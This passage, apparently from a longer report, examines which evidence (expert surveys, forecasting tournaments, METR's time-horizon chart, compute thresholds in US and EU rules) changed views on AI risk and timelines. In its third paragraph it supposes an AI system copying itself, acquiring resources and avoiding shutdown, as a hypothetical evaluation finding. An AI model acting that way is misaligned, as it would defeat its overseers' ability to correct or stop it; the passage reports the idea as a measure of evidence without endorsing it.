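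The typical respondent came to expect powerful AI much sooner without thinking it more dangerous. The 2016 result suggests that many researchers already took the risk fairly seriously before anyone had published scaling laws for language models. The change in 2023 may have been in the urgency of the problem and researchers' willingness to talk about it. The samples are imperfect because most of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

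In studies of well-informed people, arguments alone have changed few minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, debated threats to humanity for months. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

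In a follow-up the next year, the institute asked sceptical and worried forecasters what evidence would change their minds. One of the most promising answers was for evaluators such as METR to find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasters expected even that to close only a small part of the gap between the two groups, and much of their disagreement was about how the world would respond.

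The wider public may be easier to persuade. In an experiment with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that headlines warning of catastrophe from AI made readers more concerned about that danger. This supports the account based on expert warnings, though the experiment showed only the immediate effect of reading a headline.

### Whom the time-horizon chart persuaded

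The best evidence that measurements change minds comes from people who already worked on AI risk. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now expected that in 2027 a company would have AI systems so good at research that it would rather keep them than its best human researchers. Before METR's estimate, the one who expected the fastest progress had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

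Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also came to expect fully automated AI research much sooner. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow it down. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a researcher at METR, describes forecasts made in January 2026 that seemed much too cautious within about two months. All these people say what evidence changed their views and by how much, which is rare. But they already believed in the danger, and the evidence changed their estimates of when it would arrive.

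Outside that circle, people who mention the chart are easier to find than people it convinced. Witkin quotes a 2025 letter in which Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called METR's work "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI would matter greatly. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that the chart was causing excitement and unease. Investors and people afraid of AI were both looking at it, as both had looked at Kurzweil's.

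Nguyen and Fithian go further and write that the chart helped start a campaign by Bengio, the American senator Bernie Sanders and others to slow AI down. They offer no evidence of what motivated either man. Bengio had signed the letter asking for a pause two years before METR published the chart, so the chart did not cause his concern, though it may have given him a better argument.

### Trend data in reports and laws

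In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI's abilities and risks that Bengio chairs. A citation by such an influential body probably affects how officials think about the pace of progress. But the governments at the British summit decided that the risk deserved an assessment, and agreed to support one, in November 2023, 16 months before the chart existed.

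Governments have made more direct use of training compute, the quantity OpenAI plotted in 2018. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. Grok 4's training compute exceeds both thresholds.

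Lawmakers had practical reasons to base thresholds on training compute. A company can estimate the compute before training a model, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until it exists. Scaling laws also make the choice reasonable. But a threshold only selects which models to examine. It does not show that a chart persuaded legislators that those models were dangerous, since a legislator could choose the same threshold merely to exempt small companies.

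The American threshold also shows that political support can depend little on the trend. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, while the computation used to train the largest models was still growing several-fold a year.
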